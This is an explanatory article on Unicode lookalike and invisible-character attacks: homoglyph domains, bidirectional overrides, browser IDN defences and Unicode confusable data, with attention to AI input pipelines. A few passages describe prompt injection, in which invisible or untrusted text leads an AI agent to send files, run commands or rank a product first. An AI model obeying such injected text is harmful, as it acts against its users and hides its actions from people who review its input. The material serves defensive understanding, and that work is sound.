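# Lessons from homoglyph, bidirectional override and Trojan Source attacks for AI input pipelines

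## How text is encoded, displayed and read by a language model

Homoglyph, bidirectional override and Trojan Source attacks deceive readers with text whose stored characters differ from what the screen shows. All three depend on Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character of the world's writing systems. In a homoglyph attack, someone replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet so that a web address or an email seems to come from a trusted sender. In a bidirectional override attack, someone inserts invisible characters, which exist so that Arabic or Hebrew can share a line with English, to make text appear in a different order from the one in the file. Trojan Source, which security researchers published in 2021, applies this reordering to program code, so that a human reviewer reads one program and the compiler, the software that translates code for the machine,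 builds another.

For about twenty-five years people have used these methods against domain names, email and source code. Browser makers, code hosts and the Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the Unicode standard, have built defences. Language models now take in much of the same text but process it differently. Whether an old defence still works for them depends on how text gets from a file to a screen and from a file to a model.

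### Code points, glyphs and fonts

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 of these numbers, called code points, which are usually written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits, so the Latin small letter a is U+0061. In a file, each code point becomes one or more bytes, most often under the UTF-8 encoding. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) cites a figure that some 98.3% of websites used UTF-8 in July 2024. UTF-8 uses one byte for each character of ASCII, the old set of unaccented English letters, digits and punctuation, and two to four bytes for everything else.

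The Unicode Consortium assigns each character a number and leaves its shape on the screen, called a glyph, to font makers. The Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter that sets out the principles of the standard, describes the mapping from characters to glyphs as "arbitrary". An Arabic letter has different glyphs at the start, middle and end of a word, and the pair "fi" may appear as two shapes or as a single joined one. The mapping also allows two characters to have the same shape.

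Homoglyphs are characters that look the same or nearly the same. The standard example is Latin a and Cyrillic а. The resemblance depends on the font as well as the characters. A zero and a capital O are hard to tell apart in some typefaces but obviously different in one that puts a slash through the zero.

The Unicode Consortium merges duplicate characters only within a script, meaning a set of letters that people use together. French *i grec*, German *ypsilon* and English *wye* are all U+0059. Letters from different scripts keep separate codes even when they look the same, and the Consortium names Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron as a case where it tolerates the visual ambiguity. One reason is that many older character sets already distinguished these letters, and Unicode had to convert to and from those sets without loss. Another is that the correct way to process a letter can depend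 on its alphabet. The web page *Unicode's characters* gives the example of Greek Alpha and Latin A, which look the same but have different lowercase forms, α and a. A program can convert the capitals to lowercase correctly only if they have separate codes.

The Unicode Consortium also guarantees that it will never move or remove a character it has encoded. This keeps old documents readable but makes the lookalikes permanent, so any remedy has to come from the software that displays, compares or accepts text.

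### Characters that leave no mark

Some code points have no glyph and control how software lays out neighbouring characters. Each group of these code points has legitimate uses.

| Characters | Legitimate use |
|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner (U+200D, U+200C) | Ask for connected or unconnected letters, as Persian spelling sometimes requires; the joiner also fuses several emoji into one |
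| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Shows where a line may break in Thai, Khmer and other languages that put no spaces between words |
| Bidirectional controls (twelve characters, among them U+200F) | Settle the display order where right-to-left and left-to-right text meet |
| Variation selectors (among them U+FE0F) | Ask for a particular appearance of the preceding character, such as the colour form of a symbol |
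| Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) | Spell out a region inside some flag emoji |

The Tag characters mirror ASCII, and the Unicode Consortium first added them so that plain text could carry a label for its language. The scheme proved complicated and unnecessary, according to the Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, and the Consortium deprecated the characters in version 5.1. It restored most of them in version 8.0 and used them in emoji from version 9.0. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales were the first to use them, according to Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales*. The Consortium still describes Tag characters as expressing "only tag values and never textual content itself", but this rule applies to software that follows the standard and doesn't limit how a language model may interpret them.

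Deleting every invisible character would be simple but would damage ordinary text. Search programs should normally ignore invisible joiners, but the Unicode Consortium warns that these can affect spelling in Indic scripts, so filtering them out blindly may lose distinctions the user cares about. Deletion would also break some emoji. Di Cristofaro shows that the face with spiral eyes is a face and a "dizzy" symbol with a joiner between them, and without the joiner the reader sees two pictures.

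### From stored order to displayed order

Unicode text is stored in logical order, roughly the order in which a person types it. A line that mixes Hebrew and English is displayed in a different order, which the bidirectional algorithm (Unicode Consortium, 2026) determines one paragraph at a time. The algorithm starts from each character's type. Letters are strong and have their own direction, most digits are weak, and spaces and most punctuation are neutral. The algorithm uses these types to give each character a level, which is even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text. A neutral character takes the direction of the text around it, or the direction of the enclosing text if its two sides disagree. Then, on each line, the algorithm reverses every run of characters at the highest level, then every run at the next level down or higher, and so on down to the lowest odd level.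 In the Consortium's example, capitals stand for right-to-left letters. The stored text "car means CAR." has level 1 for the three capitals and level 0 for everything else, so one reversal produces "car means RAC.", which is correct for someone who reads the last word from right to left.

Character types sometimes produce the wrong display order. An exclamation mark at the end of a Hebrew quotation in an English sentence has Hebrew on one side and English on the other, so it takes the English direction and appears at the wrong end of the quotation. Adding an invisible right-to-left mark after it corrects its position. Other controls act on whole stretches of text. Embeddings and isolates set off a phrase that runs the other way, and overrides force every character in a stretch into one direction, whatever its type. The Unicode Consortium gives part numbers that mix Hebrew letters, English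 letters and digits as a use for overrides, but advises writers to avoid overrides wherever possible because of security concerns. All these controls change only the displayed order, which is the only order a person reading the screen sees. Programs that compare or parse text are supposed to ignore the controls and use the stored order, which does not change.

### Two kinds of normalization

Ordinary text also contains harmless duplicates, which the Consortium's standard normalization forms remove. The letter Ç can be one code point, or a plain C followed by a combining cedilla. Correct software displays the two identically, and Unicode defines them as canonically equivalent. Two normalization forms matter here. NFC, the more cautious one, rewrites both versions as the single code point. NFKC does the same and also merges compatibility variants, which are characters that share a meaning but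 may differ in appearance. For example, it turns the single character for the joined "fi" into an f and an i.

NFKC can change the meaning of text. For instance, it replaces superscripts with ordinary digits, so 2⁵ becomes 25. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) compares NFKC to changing the case of letters, which helps identify core meanings but sometimes alters text inappropriately, and warns against applying it blindly.

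Both normalization forms are limited as security measures. They leave Cyrillic а unchanged because it is a different letter from Latin a, not a variant of it, although the two have the same shape. They also preserve variation selectors, by design. For lookalikes, the Unicode Consortium publishes separate data and a separate comparison form called the skeleton.

### Tokens, prompts and agents

A language model computes on numbers, which a program called the tokenizer supplies. The tokenizer splits text into units called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and passes on each token's number. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with the 256 possible byte values, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary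 reaches the planned size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text. A common word usually becomes one token, while a rare string stays in fragments, some perhaps a single byte long.

A byte-level tokenizer can encode any text because its vocabulary includes every byte. An invisible character becomes one or more tokens, like any other character. Other tokenizers start from characters, and some apply NFKC normalization first, so two models can receive different input from the same file.

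Each token number then selects a list of values that the model learned in training, and the model starts its computation from those values. Fonts don't affect this process. A model that receives a screenshot instead works from pixels, so, like a person, it cannot visually distinguish a perfect homoglyph from the character it imitates.

Before a model answers, the software around it combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task requires into one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give outside documents less authority, but training does not guarantee that they always will. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. In a mild case, a product page might tell AI assistants to rank the product first, and an assistant would do so.

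Injected instructions can do more harm when the language model is an agent. An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a browser, a file system or a mail account, and that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. Files, web pages, messages, tool descriptions and tool results all reach the model as tool input, and an instruction injected into any of them can lead the agent to send a file or run a command. People who check tool input beforehand see only what their screens display, so they would miss an instruction written in invisible characters.

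### One word, three readings

Replacing the second letter of "paypal" with the Cyrillic а (U+0430) produces "pаypal", which still looks like the payment company's name in most fonts. Where a font draws the Latin and Cyrillic letters identically, a reader cannot tell them apart by sight.

A program that compares the two strings code point by code point finds that the first letters match but the second letters differ, with U+0061 in one string and U+0430 in the other, so it reports that the strings differ. In UTF-8, the ordinary word takes six bytes and the altered one seven. A search for the ordinary spelling misses the altered one, as does a filter that lists only the ordinary spelling. NFC and NFKC normalization leave both strings unchanged. The program does not detect that the words look alike unless a programmer has added a test for mixed scripts or known lookalikes.

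A byte-level tokenizer receives the same seven bytes. The ordinary spelling is common on the web, so the tokenizer probably merges its letters into one or two tokens. In the altered word, the two bytes of the Cyrillic letter prevent those merges, and the tokenizer is likely to return a token for "p", a token for the Cyrillic letter and one or more tokens for the remaining letters. The exact split depends on the vocabulary. The model may still connect the result with the company, because its training data included odd spellings. Or it may point out a foreign letter that no human reader would have noticed, or fail to recognize the word.

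Disagreements of this sort can arise even when nobody is trying to fool the software. Di Cristofaro took the sentence "No matter what, love is love!", added emojis and homoglyphs, and expected a person to count eight words, seven of them distinct. Among programs that linguists use to count words, AntConc found nine, while LancsBox X and Sketch Engine each found thirteen. Emojis account for part of the gap, so the figures do not isolate the effect of homoglyphs, and the programs tested were not language models.

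A person, a program and a language model can each read different text from the same bytes, and an attacker exploits whichever difference suits the purpose. A lookalike domain name misleads a person about where the address leads, although the computer handles it correctly. A disguised word in a spam message gets past the filter but is still readable to a person. Hidden characters in a document may cause a model to act on a sentence that its user never saw.

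## Lookalike domain names and the browser address bar

In the web's first decade, domain names could contain only the letters a to z, digits and hyphens, so impostors had to imitate famous names with swaps such as a zero for an o or a 1 for an l. Around 2000, standards bodies began planning domain names in other alphabets. Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher, doctoral students at the Technion in Israel, saw that this would make much more convincing imitations possible, and they registered a domain to prove it.

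### A second microsoft.com

*The Homograph Attack*, by Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, begins with a fraud that used no lookalike letters. In April 2000 somebody published a false story that a buyer was about to pay roughly twice the market value of PairGain Technologies. The page copied the look of Bloomberg's news service, and a message on a Yahoo board for PairGain investors linked to it. The shares rose 31% and then fell sharply. The link used a bare numerical address, which a careful reader might have found odd. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher argued that an address spelled with Russian lookalike letters would mislead even the most careful reader.

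*The Homograph Attack* came out in December 2001, and the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* printed a short version in February 2002. As a demonstration, the two students registered a name that looks like microsoft.com but contains the Russian letters с and о. They registered it legally through Register.com, an ordinary seller of domain names, according to Gabrilovich's page on the paper. Most browsers then needed an extra program to handle such a name, and some displayed a meaningless string instead. The students worried more about what would happen once browsers supported these names properly. They imagined a criminal who registers a lookalike of a bank's name, passes all traffic through to the real bank so that nothing seems wrong, and breaks into popular portals to replace links to the bank with links to the false address. Customers who bookmarked the false address might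 hand over their passwords for years.

The designers of the new names had already excluded some confusing characters, such as the many variants of the hyphen, but not с and о, which are ordinary letters that Russian names need. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher considered several other defences. A ban on names that mix alphabets would be the simplest, but they thought it would block useful names such as CNNenEspañol.com. (However, Unicode classes ñ as a Latin letter, so a test that compares scripts rather than national alphabets would accept that name.) A browser could colour every international letter, which many users would find intrusive, or colour only suspicious names, such as those that mix letters within a word. For more security, the browser could keep a map of identical letters, use it to look for registered names that resemble the requested one, and warn the user of a match.

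Browsers eventually adopted both a mixed-script check and a map of lookalike characters. The mixed-script check cannot catch a name written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes, and Chrome did not add a test for such names until 2017.

### Punycode and Nameprep

The domain name system, which turns names into network addresses, still works in ASCII. Names in other scripts, called internationalized domain names (IDNs), therefore need an ASCII encoding. The first specification appeared in 2003, and a revised one, IDNA2008, replaced it a few years later, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ*.

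The encoding is called Punycode, and software applies it separately to each label, the part of a name between dots. Punycode copies the label's ASCII characters, adds a hyphen, and then adds a few letters and digits that record which other characters belong in the label and where they go. The prefix "xn--" marks the result. So öbb.at becomes xn--bb-eka.at, where "bb" is copied from the original and "eka" encodes an ö at the front. If a label has no ASCII characters, everything after the prefix is code. A browser can reverse the process exactly and show the ö again.

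A lookalike of microsoft.com is encoded differently from the real domain, so the domain name system always treats them as separate names. A person can mistake one for the other only when a browser decodes the lookalike name and displays it.

Under the 2003 specification, software first ran each label through a procedure called Nameprep, which deleted certain characters, converted capitals to lowercase and applied NFKC normalization. This let people who typed the same name in slightly different ways reach the same site. It also removed some lookalikes. In the discussion that followed the 2005 attack described below, Mozilla developers worried about double-width letters, ligatures and decorative font variants, but noted that NFKC already merged them with ordinary letters. Lowercasing also helps with pairs such as Greek Alpha and Latin A, which look alike only as capitals.

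Nameprep left Cyrillic а unchanged, as NFKC always does. Merging it with Latin a would have been a poor idea because Nameprep determines which domain a person reaches. A Russian word and a Latin string that resembles it would have become one domain with one owner, and DNS would have returned Russian names with Latin letters in them. The resemblance also varies by font, while DNS needs one fixed answer. Software that detects lookalikes has to compare names without rewriting them, so that work fell to browsers and registries.

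### The PayPal demonstration of 2005

By early 2005 nearly every browser except Internet Explorer could display IDNs without an add-on. Eric Johanson, working with a group of security enthusiasts called the Shmoo Group, registered a lookalike of paypal.com that contained a single Cyrillic letter. He notified browser makers on 19 January and presented the attack at the ShmooCon conference on 6 February. Two days later Kovacs (2005) passed Johanson's advisory to the Bugtraq security mailing list in *The state of homograph attacks*. Firefox 1.0, Safari 1.2.5 and Opera 7.54 all showed the false address as paypal.com, and Internet Explorer users were safe only because their browser had no built-in IDN support.

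Encryption certificates gave no protection. A certificate confirms that the visitor has reached the named domain, and an impostor can get a valid one for a domain he owns. Johanson noticed that two browsers, OmniWeb and Konqueror, raised a certificate error on his site because they compared the certificate with the Unicode form of the name instead of its Punycode form. He wanted Firefox to do the same. Another participant in his Mozilla bug report, *Protect against homograph attacks (spoofing using punycode IDNs)*, replied that the change would either make encryption unusable for every honest IDN site or do nothing against the attack.

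Johanson also asked Firefox to warn users whenever a name used Punycode. He sent a similar report to Opera's developers, and Yngve Pettersen replied that such a warning would be "maddening for Chinese and Japanese websurfers" and would annoy French, German and Scandinavian ones as well. He thought domain sellers should limit the combinations of characters they accept, as the Norwegian registry did but Verisign, which runs .com, did not yet. He added that Opera's password manager and cookies would not mistake the false site for the true one. In every case discussed here, software that matches the stored name exactly can distinguish names that look the same to a reader, and Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* still lists password managers among the protections for users.

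Opera did not change its browser, but Mozilla's developers turned IDN support off by default, as Netcraft's *Firefox to Disable IDN Support as Phishing Defense* reported that month. Firefox 1.0 had a setting for this, but it didn't work. Version 1.0.1 displayed every IDN as Punycode, according to Mozilla's *Internationalized Domain Name (IDN) homograph spoofing* (2005). Mozilla called this a temporary measure until registries, standards bodies and browser makers could agree on a plan.

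### From trusted registries to rules about scripts

Mozilla's next response was a whitelist of top-level domains, the last parts of names, such as .com or .de. Firefox displayed an IDN in its own script only if the registry, the organisation that runs the top-level domain, had published which characters it permits and had procedures to stop different owners from holding lookalike names. CircleID's *Mozilla Implements TLD Whitelist for Firefox in Response to IDN Homographs* reported 21 top-level domains on the list at that stage. Each registry had to apply separately, and Mozilla sometimes required policy changes before approving it. Firefox also did not display certain characters anywhere, including invisible ones and those that resemble the slash and dot that separate the parts of an address.

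According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, the whitelist gave fairly good protection, and every copy of Firefox displayed names the same way. But a legitimate Greek or Thai name appeared as code if its registry had never applied to join the whitelist. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, was also about to approve many new top-level domains, and Mozilla did not expect to keep up. In 2012 Mozilla decided to also display a label outside the whitelist in its own script if all its letters came from one script, or from one of a few combinations that real languages use. Japanese, for example, ordinarily mixes Chinese characters with two syllabaries and some Latin. Mozilla hoped that people who read a script would notice near-lookalikes within it.

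Johanson helped expose another weakness in the whitelist. Mozilla had added .com, .net and .name to it after consulting Verisign, but dangerous names registered before Verisign began its checks were still valid. In June 2013, Firefox 22 removed all three from the list and applied the script rules to them, according to Mozilla's *Homograph domain spoofing in .com, .net and .name* (2013).

Other browsers based the decision on the user's language settings. Internet Explorer displayed a script only if it belonged to one of the computer's languages, and Chrome used the language list in its preferences, so someone who wanted to see Chinese domain names in Chinese characters had to add Chinese. Google dropped this approach with Chrome 51. Under Jungshik Shin's *Implement a new IDN display policy*, the decision depended only on the name, with rules on script mixing close to Mozilla's. Schappo (2016),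 in *good changes in google chrome*, removed every language except English from his settings, and the names he tried still appeared in their own scripts.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, later tightened its rules so that Latin letters could mix only with Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The developers reasoned that the big registries already refused other mixtures with Latin, so the change would not harm honest domain owners and would protect users from registries with looser rules. They coordinated the change with Mozilla.

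### An "apple" without a Latin letter

A mixed-script check misses a name written entirely in lookalike letters from another alphabet. Some short words can be written this way, and people noticed this early. On 8 February 2005, two days after Johanson's presentation, Geoff Sisson commented under CircleID's *IDN and Homographs Spoofing* about a short .com name written purely in Cyrillic that looked English in many browsers. He warned readers not to treat the registries' guidelines as "a magic bullet". A year later another commenter said he had bought such a name for fun.

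In *Phishing with Unicode Domains* (2017), Zheng describes buying a .com domain whose first label is five Cyrillic characters that look like "apple". Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed it in Cyrillic because the label used only one script and so passed their check for mixed scripts. In the font that Chrome and Firefox used for the address bar, Zheng could see no difference from the real name. To tell them apart, a user would have had to inspect the certificate or copy the address elsewhere. Safari showed the Punycode form. Internet Explorer was vulnerable only on computers with Russian or another Cyrillic language enabled.

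Zheng had reported the problem to Chrome and Firefox on 20 January 2017. Google's fix reached users in Chrome 58, around the time he published in April. The fix checked whether all the Cyrillic letters in a label belonged to a set of 22 that resemble Latin letters. If they did, and the top-level domain was in ASCII, Chrome showed Punycode. Shin estimated that the change affected about 2,800 of roughly one million IDNs under .com.

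Mozilla declined to copy it, and Mozilla's *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux* records the argument. Gervase Markham, who had shaped Firefox's policy, argued that responsible registries either block a lookalike or reserve it for the owner of the original, so some people had bought such names in good faith. He also argued that singling out Cyrillic because it resembles Latin would make it a second-class script, and that users of Latin letters would resent the same treatment if the internet had begun as a Russian invention. He doubted that the attack mattered in practice, because he had never seen anyone lose anything of value to it and thought phishers made enough money without it.

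His colleagues did not all agree. One asked why Mozilla should trust registries that had plainly not done their job. Dan Veditz, of Mozilla's security team, pointed out that a registry controls only the name it sells. The owner can add any subdomain without asking, so the registry cannot block lookalikes there. Marco Bonardo noted that Chrome, the browser with the largest market share, already showed the names in question as Punycode, so Firefox could not help their owners much by continuing to display them normally. Several people suggested relying on Safe Browsing, Google's service that blocks known malicious sites. Shin liked the idea and described his own rule as a stopgap, but said no such list is updated quickly enough to stop an attacker who registers a domain and uses it on one victim a few hours later.

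I find Veditz's objection hard to answer, because it applies even if every registry behaves perfectly.

In March 2018 Krebs on Security (2018), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, showed readers an all-Cyrillic imitation of ca.com, the address of the software firm CA Technologies. Chrome, Safari and recent versions of Internet Explorer and Edge displayed it as xn--80a7a.com. The article explained how Firefox users could get the same result by changing a hidden setting. It also included a statement from Mozilla, which again said that registries were best placed to solve the problem.

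Mozilla then gradually changed its position. Firefox 110 adopted a set of Chromium's tests, according to Mozilla's *Adopt chromium idn_spoof_checker rules to prevent Address Bar Spoofing*. In August 2024, a user complained in the Mozilla thread *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working* that the hidden setting no longer worked in a test version. The engineer Henri Sivonen replied by restating the old policy against breaking Cyrillic names outside Cyrillic top-level domains, and his colleague Valentin Gosu announced that a fix for the "apple" name was on its way. Sivonen restored the setting.

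### What Chromium and Firefox do now

Chrome judges each label of a name separately and shows Punycode as soon as a label fails one of these tests, which follow Chromium's published policy:

1. The stored code must decode without an error, such as a forbidden character or a breach of the rules for right-to-left text.
2. Every character must be on Unicode's list of those suitable for identifiers, and none may be on Chrome's own list of exclusions.
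3. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek may not mix with one another. Unaccented Latin letters may appear beside Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing, and Chinese characters may combine with the Japanese and Korean scripts or with Bopomofo, a phonetic script for Chinese.
4. All digits must come from one numbering system.
5. The label may not contain invisible elements, such as the same combining mark twice in a row, or characters outside their normal use. The Catalan middle dot, for example, belongs between two l's.
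6. The label must pass Unicode's test for mixed-script confusables.
7. If every letter in the label is a lookalike from a single other script, the top-level domain has to be one where that script is at home. For Cyrillic these include .ru and .ua.
8. The label may not consist only of digits and characters that imitate digits, or match one of a set of dangerous patterns.
9. The name may not have the same skeleton as one of the most popular domains once Chrome has removed accents.

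A name that passes all nine checks appears in its own script. Chrome also shows a full-page warning when a site's skeleton matches that of a site the user has recently engaged with or one of the 500 most popular domains. Chrome skips the warning if the user visits the site often enough, if the site is on Chrome's list of known domains, or if the user has dismissed the warning in that tab. Companies that buy lookalikes of their own names can avoid the warning by redirecting them to the main address. The matching happens on the user's device and needs a browsing history and a list of popular sites, so an AI agent that fetches a link with a simple download tool has neither the warning nor the address bar.

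In version 147, according to Debian's copy of *nsIDNService.cpp*, Firefox first checks the hidden setting. If it is on, every IDN appears as Punycode. Otherwise Firefox looks for characters on its blocklist and then checks the label one character at a time. Each character must be suitable for identifiers, and the scripts must form a permitted combination, which Mozilla's *nsIDNService* defines as a single script or Latin with the scripts of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Firefox allows some characters only under certain top-level domains, such as Icelandic eth and thorn under .is and .fo, the Azerbaijani ə under .az, and the middle dot under .cat. Chinese characters that resemble Latin letters or punctuation must appear next to suitable characters. Firefox also rejects mixed numbering systems, repeated combining marks, and marks from a different script than their base letter.

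Firefox's last step is to check the label as a whole. It shows Punycode for labels made only of digits and digit lookalikes, and for Thai lookalikes outside .th. It also does so when all the Cyrillic letters in a label resemble Latin ones, except under Cyrillic top-level domains and eight others, including .bg, .kz and .ru. Mozilla rejected this Cyrillic check in 2017, and it now runs only when a browser preference is on.

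The main remaining difference is that Chrome compares a label with the names of popular sites, whereas Firefox checks only whether the label is made of suspicious parts. A Mozilla developer recalled an old effort, never completed, to ship a list of the 500 or so top sites. Such a comparison catches accented or otherwise altered versions of a listed name that script rules must allow, but it does not protect a small bank or a local charity that is not on the list.

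Neither set of rules has proved complete. Around 2020, researchers at the University of Illinois reported to Mozilla that certain kinds of lookalike names consistently appeared in their deceptive form. The software that displays addresses can also have bugs. *CVE-2025-3029* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes one in which certain Unicode characters in an address could hide a page's true origin. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 137.

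### What registries must do

ICANN published its first guidelines for internationalized domain names in June 2003, before most browsers could display such names. In the 2007 version, it told registries to limit each label to a single script, with exceptions for languages such as Japanese that are normally written in several. The current version, *Guidelines for the Implementation of Internationalized Domain Names Version 4.1* (2022), is binding on registries that run generic top-level domains under contract with ICANN and advisory for country domains such as .de and .ru.

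ICANN (2024) describes the guidelines as contractually binding through its standard agreements with registries and registrars, the companies that sell names to the public. Its example of what they prevent is a ticket-selling name in which a Greek omicron replaces one Latin o. Browsers already show such mixed-script names as code. The duty to block lookalikes within a single script has been weaker. A commenter on Mozilla's 2017 thread complained that registries "may" block them under the draft guidelines, where he wanted "must". ICANN's board later postponed several items of that draft, according to ICANN (2012), a page that lists the successive versions.

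Sullivan (2018), an internet engineer writing on a mailing list about domain names, pointed out that ICANN has no contract with most country registries and cannot make rules for the whole system. He also thought ICANN's agreement with Verisign for .com, where Zheng had bought his domain a year earlier, had no rule against script mixing.

Choosing the permitted characters is a large job. ASCII offers 63 usable characters for domain names. Unicode 17.0 has 159,801 characters in 172 scripts, and people who use each script choose which of its characters to permit, according to ICANN's *How It Works Internationalized Domain Names* (2026). They can judge better than a browser maker which letters their languages need. But a committee for Cyrillic has no reason to leave out а, so its work cannot prevent the "apple" problem unless a registry also compares new names with those already sold.

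### How often people meet lookalikes

Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006), in *Cutting through the Confusion*, measured how many lookalike domain names were registered and how often people visited them. For nine days they recorded every outgoing web request from the University of Washington's computer science department, a total of 452,654 requests from 828 computers to 3,425 web domains. For each domain they generated imitations by replacing up to three characters with others from Unicode's draft list of confusables, and checked whether anyone had registered them. They did the same for the 500 most popular sites worldwide.

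One study found 399 registered lookalikes of domains that people in a university department had visited. The lookalikes imitated 298 sites, about 9% of those visited. No computer in the department had visited any of the lookalikes.

Most of the lookalikes used only ASCII characters. Just 12% of those in the department's list, and 15% of those for the popular sites, used any others. Of these international lookalikes, 80% imitated the most popular 30% of sites. Fewer than 3% had three substitutions. The researchers missed little by stopping at three, since a full search of 48,552 possible imitations of microsoft.com and 3,456 of paypal.com found only one more.

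They then visited each site by hand. Advertising was by far the most common use. Very few sites copied the original, and none of those asked for sensitive information. Some were parodies, and others warned visitors about lookalike domains.

Holgers and his colleagues concluded that these attacks were rare and not severe at the time. The least secure part of their evidence is the absence of victims in one computer science department. Computer scientists are probably harder to fool than most people, and if one computer in a thousand fell victim every nine days, a sample of 828 would still show no victims about 44% of the time. The result also doesn't rule out an attack aimed at a chosen person. The researchers expected the international share to grow once Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, could display IDNs on its own.

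Later evidence is more piecemeal. In 2017 Shin counted 2,800 .com names that a rule would catch, and Veditz asked at the time how many were legitimate and how many were demonstrations like Zheng's. A more recent report to Mozilla concerned a real phishing site that imitated ripple.com with a .net address in which one letter was altered. The developer who assessed it wondered why the attackers had bothered, since the normally spelled ripple.net was for sale. His remark is consistent with Markham's impression and the 2006 measurements. A convincing false address rarely needs a foreign alphabet, so good defences against lookalike letters may do little to reduce phishing overall.

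### The cost to readers of other scripts

Every rule described here disadvantages people who don't write in Latin letters, but to very different degrees. Firefox 1.0.1 displayed all their addresses as Punycode. The whitelist did the same for whole countries whose registries had not applied. Rules based on the user's language treated a Russian speaker with an English copy of Windows as someone who couldn't read Russian, and a business could not tell which of its customers would see its address in readable form. These rules also failed to protect readers from lookalikes within their own language. A Japanese participant in the 2017 thread pointed out that the Chinese character for "mouth" and a katakana syllable look the same in most Japanese fonts.

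Chrome's whole-script rule affects far fewer names, under 0.3% of IDNs in .com. It also exempts .ru and similar domains, which the test proposed in 2017 would have covered, and this removes much of what Veditz feared then. Affected sites still work, but their owners lose a readable address, and some ordinary Russian words consist entirely of letters with Latin lookalikes. On these numbers the rule seems worth having, but it is one-sided, because a Latin name that resembles a Cyrillic one keeps its normal appearance. Veditz thought that even a matching restriction on Latin names under Cyrillic domains would be fair only in a legalistic sense, given the long dominance of .com.

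Showing Punycode to everyone, as several angry Firefox users demanded, would also be a poor defence for people who use addresses in non-Latin scripts. An English reader who sees "xn--" where "apple" should be has a clear warning, but a Bulgarian whose bank has a Cyrillic address would see "xn--" on both the real site and any imitation, and would have to compare strings of meaningless letters to tell them apart.

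## Unicode's data and tests for confusable characters

The address-bar rules of Chrome and Firefox draw on data and tests from the Unicode Consortium. Programmers also use these to check usernames and chat nicknames. The Consortium designed them for names rather than sentences, so they are less useful for software that reads whole documents.

### Technical Report 36 and Technical Standard 39

The Consortium describes the problems in a report and the mechanisms for handling them in a separate standard. Davis (2004), then at IBM, drafted Technical Report 36 four months before Johanson presented his false PayPal address. Davis and Suignard (2010), in *Unicode Security Considerations*, separate visual problems, in which a person misreads the screen, from non-visual ones, in which a program mishandles the stored text. The visual problems in the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update Unicode Technical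 Report #36* (2014) include lookalike characters within one script or across scripts, fonts that draw text badly, bidirectional reordering, and characters that look like the punctuation in web addresses.

According to the Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report*, nobody has maintained Report 36 since 2014, newer standards have replaced parts of it, and some of its advice may be misleading. The current guidance is Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, which reached version 18.0.0 on 27 August 2026. Its editors still ask readers to be familiar with Report 36 first.

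Standard 39 covers identifiers, which are strings that each refer to one particular thing, such as domain names, usernames or variables in a program. The Unicode Consortium notes that excluding a character from identifiers does not affect its use in documents.

An AI agent's tool input contains both identifiers and running text. The tests suit identifiers, such as file names, tool names and web addresses. The body of a web page or an email is running text, where one paragraph may legitimately contain a Greek formula, a Russian quotation and an emoji.

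### Which characters a name may contain

The General Security Profile in Standard 39 assigns every code point a status, Allowed or Restricted, and a type that gives the reason for that status.

| Status | Type | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Recommended | Letters and digits of scripts in widespread everyday use |
| Allowed | Inclusion | Exceptions that some languages need inside words, such as the Catalan middle dot |
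| Restricted | Not a character, or deprecated | Unassigned and private-use code points, control codes, and characters the Consortium advises against |
| Restricted | Default ignorable | Invisible characters, among them bidirectional controls, variation selectors and most Tag characters |
| Restricted | Not NFKC | Characters that NFKC would replace, such as the joined "fi" |
| Restricted | Not XID | Characters that Unicode's basic definition of an identifier leaves out, such as most punctuation |
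| Restricted | Excluded or limited-use script | Letters of historic scripts and of scripts with few users |
| Restricted | Obsolete, technical or uncommon | Rare characters in otherwise common scripts |

The Consortium's data file lists only the Allowed characters, and anything absent from it counts as Restricted. A newly encoded character therefore stays out of names until somebody allows it. A filter that lists forbidden characters has the weakness of accepting every new character that nobody has yet added to the list.

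Most software does not use the Allowed set unchanged. A programmer starts with the characters that the software's own syntax supports, keeps those that are also Allowed, and then adds any exceptions the software needs. A programming language might add back the dollar sign, for example. A character's status can also change between versions as the Unicode Consortium learns more about its use, so a name that was acceptable one year may contain a Restricted character the next. For new registrations, the Consortium suggests treating a flagged character as a "soft no", which the applicant can appeal.

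The Consortium relaxes these rules when a name becomes more like prose, as its profile for email addresses shows. Any non-ASCII characters in the part before the @ sign must be Allowed. The sender's display name, the quoted text that often precedes the address, may mix scripts and include emoji. It may not contain more than four combining marks in a row, or any embeddings, isolates or overrides, which could reorder the characters outside the quotation marks.

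The General Security Profile allows Cyrillic а because it is an everyday letter in Russian, so detecting it in "pаypal" requires checking the whole name.

### Mixed scripts and restriction levels

A mixed-script check tests whether all the characters in a name could belong to one writing system. The software looks up the set of scripts for each character. The set includes Latin for a Latin p and only Cyrillic for a Cyrillic а. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script. If no script appears in every character's set, the name is mixed-script.

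Ordinary Japanese would fail this test, so the Consortium adds combined entries for whole writing systems. A word with one letter from each Japanese syllabary, hiragana and katakana, passes because each letter's set includes "Japanese".

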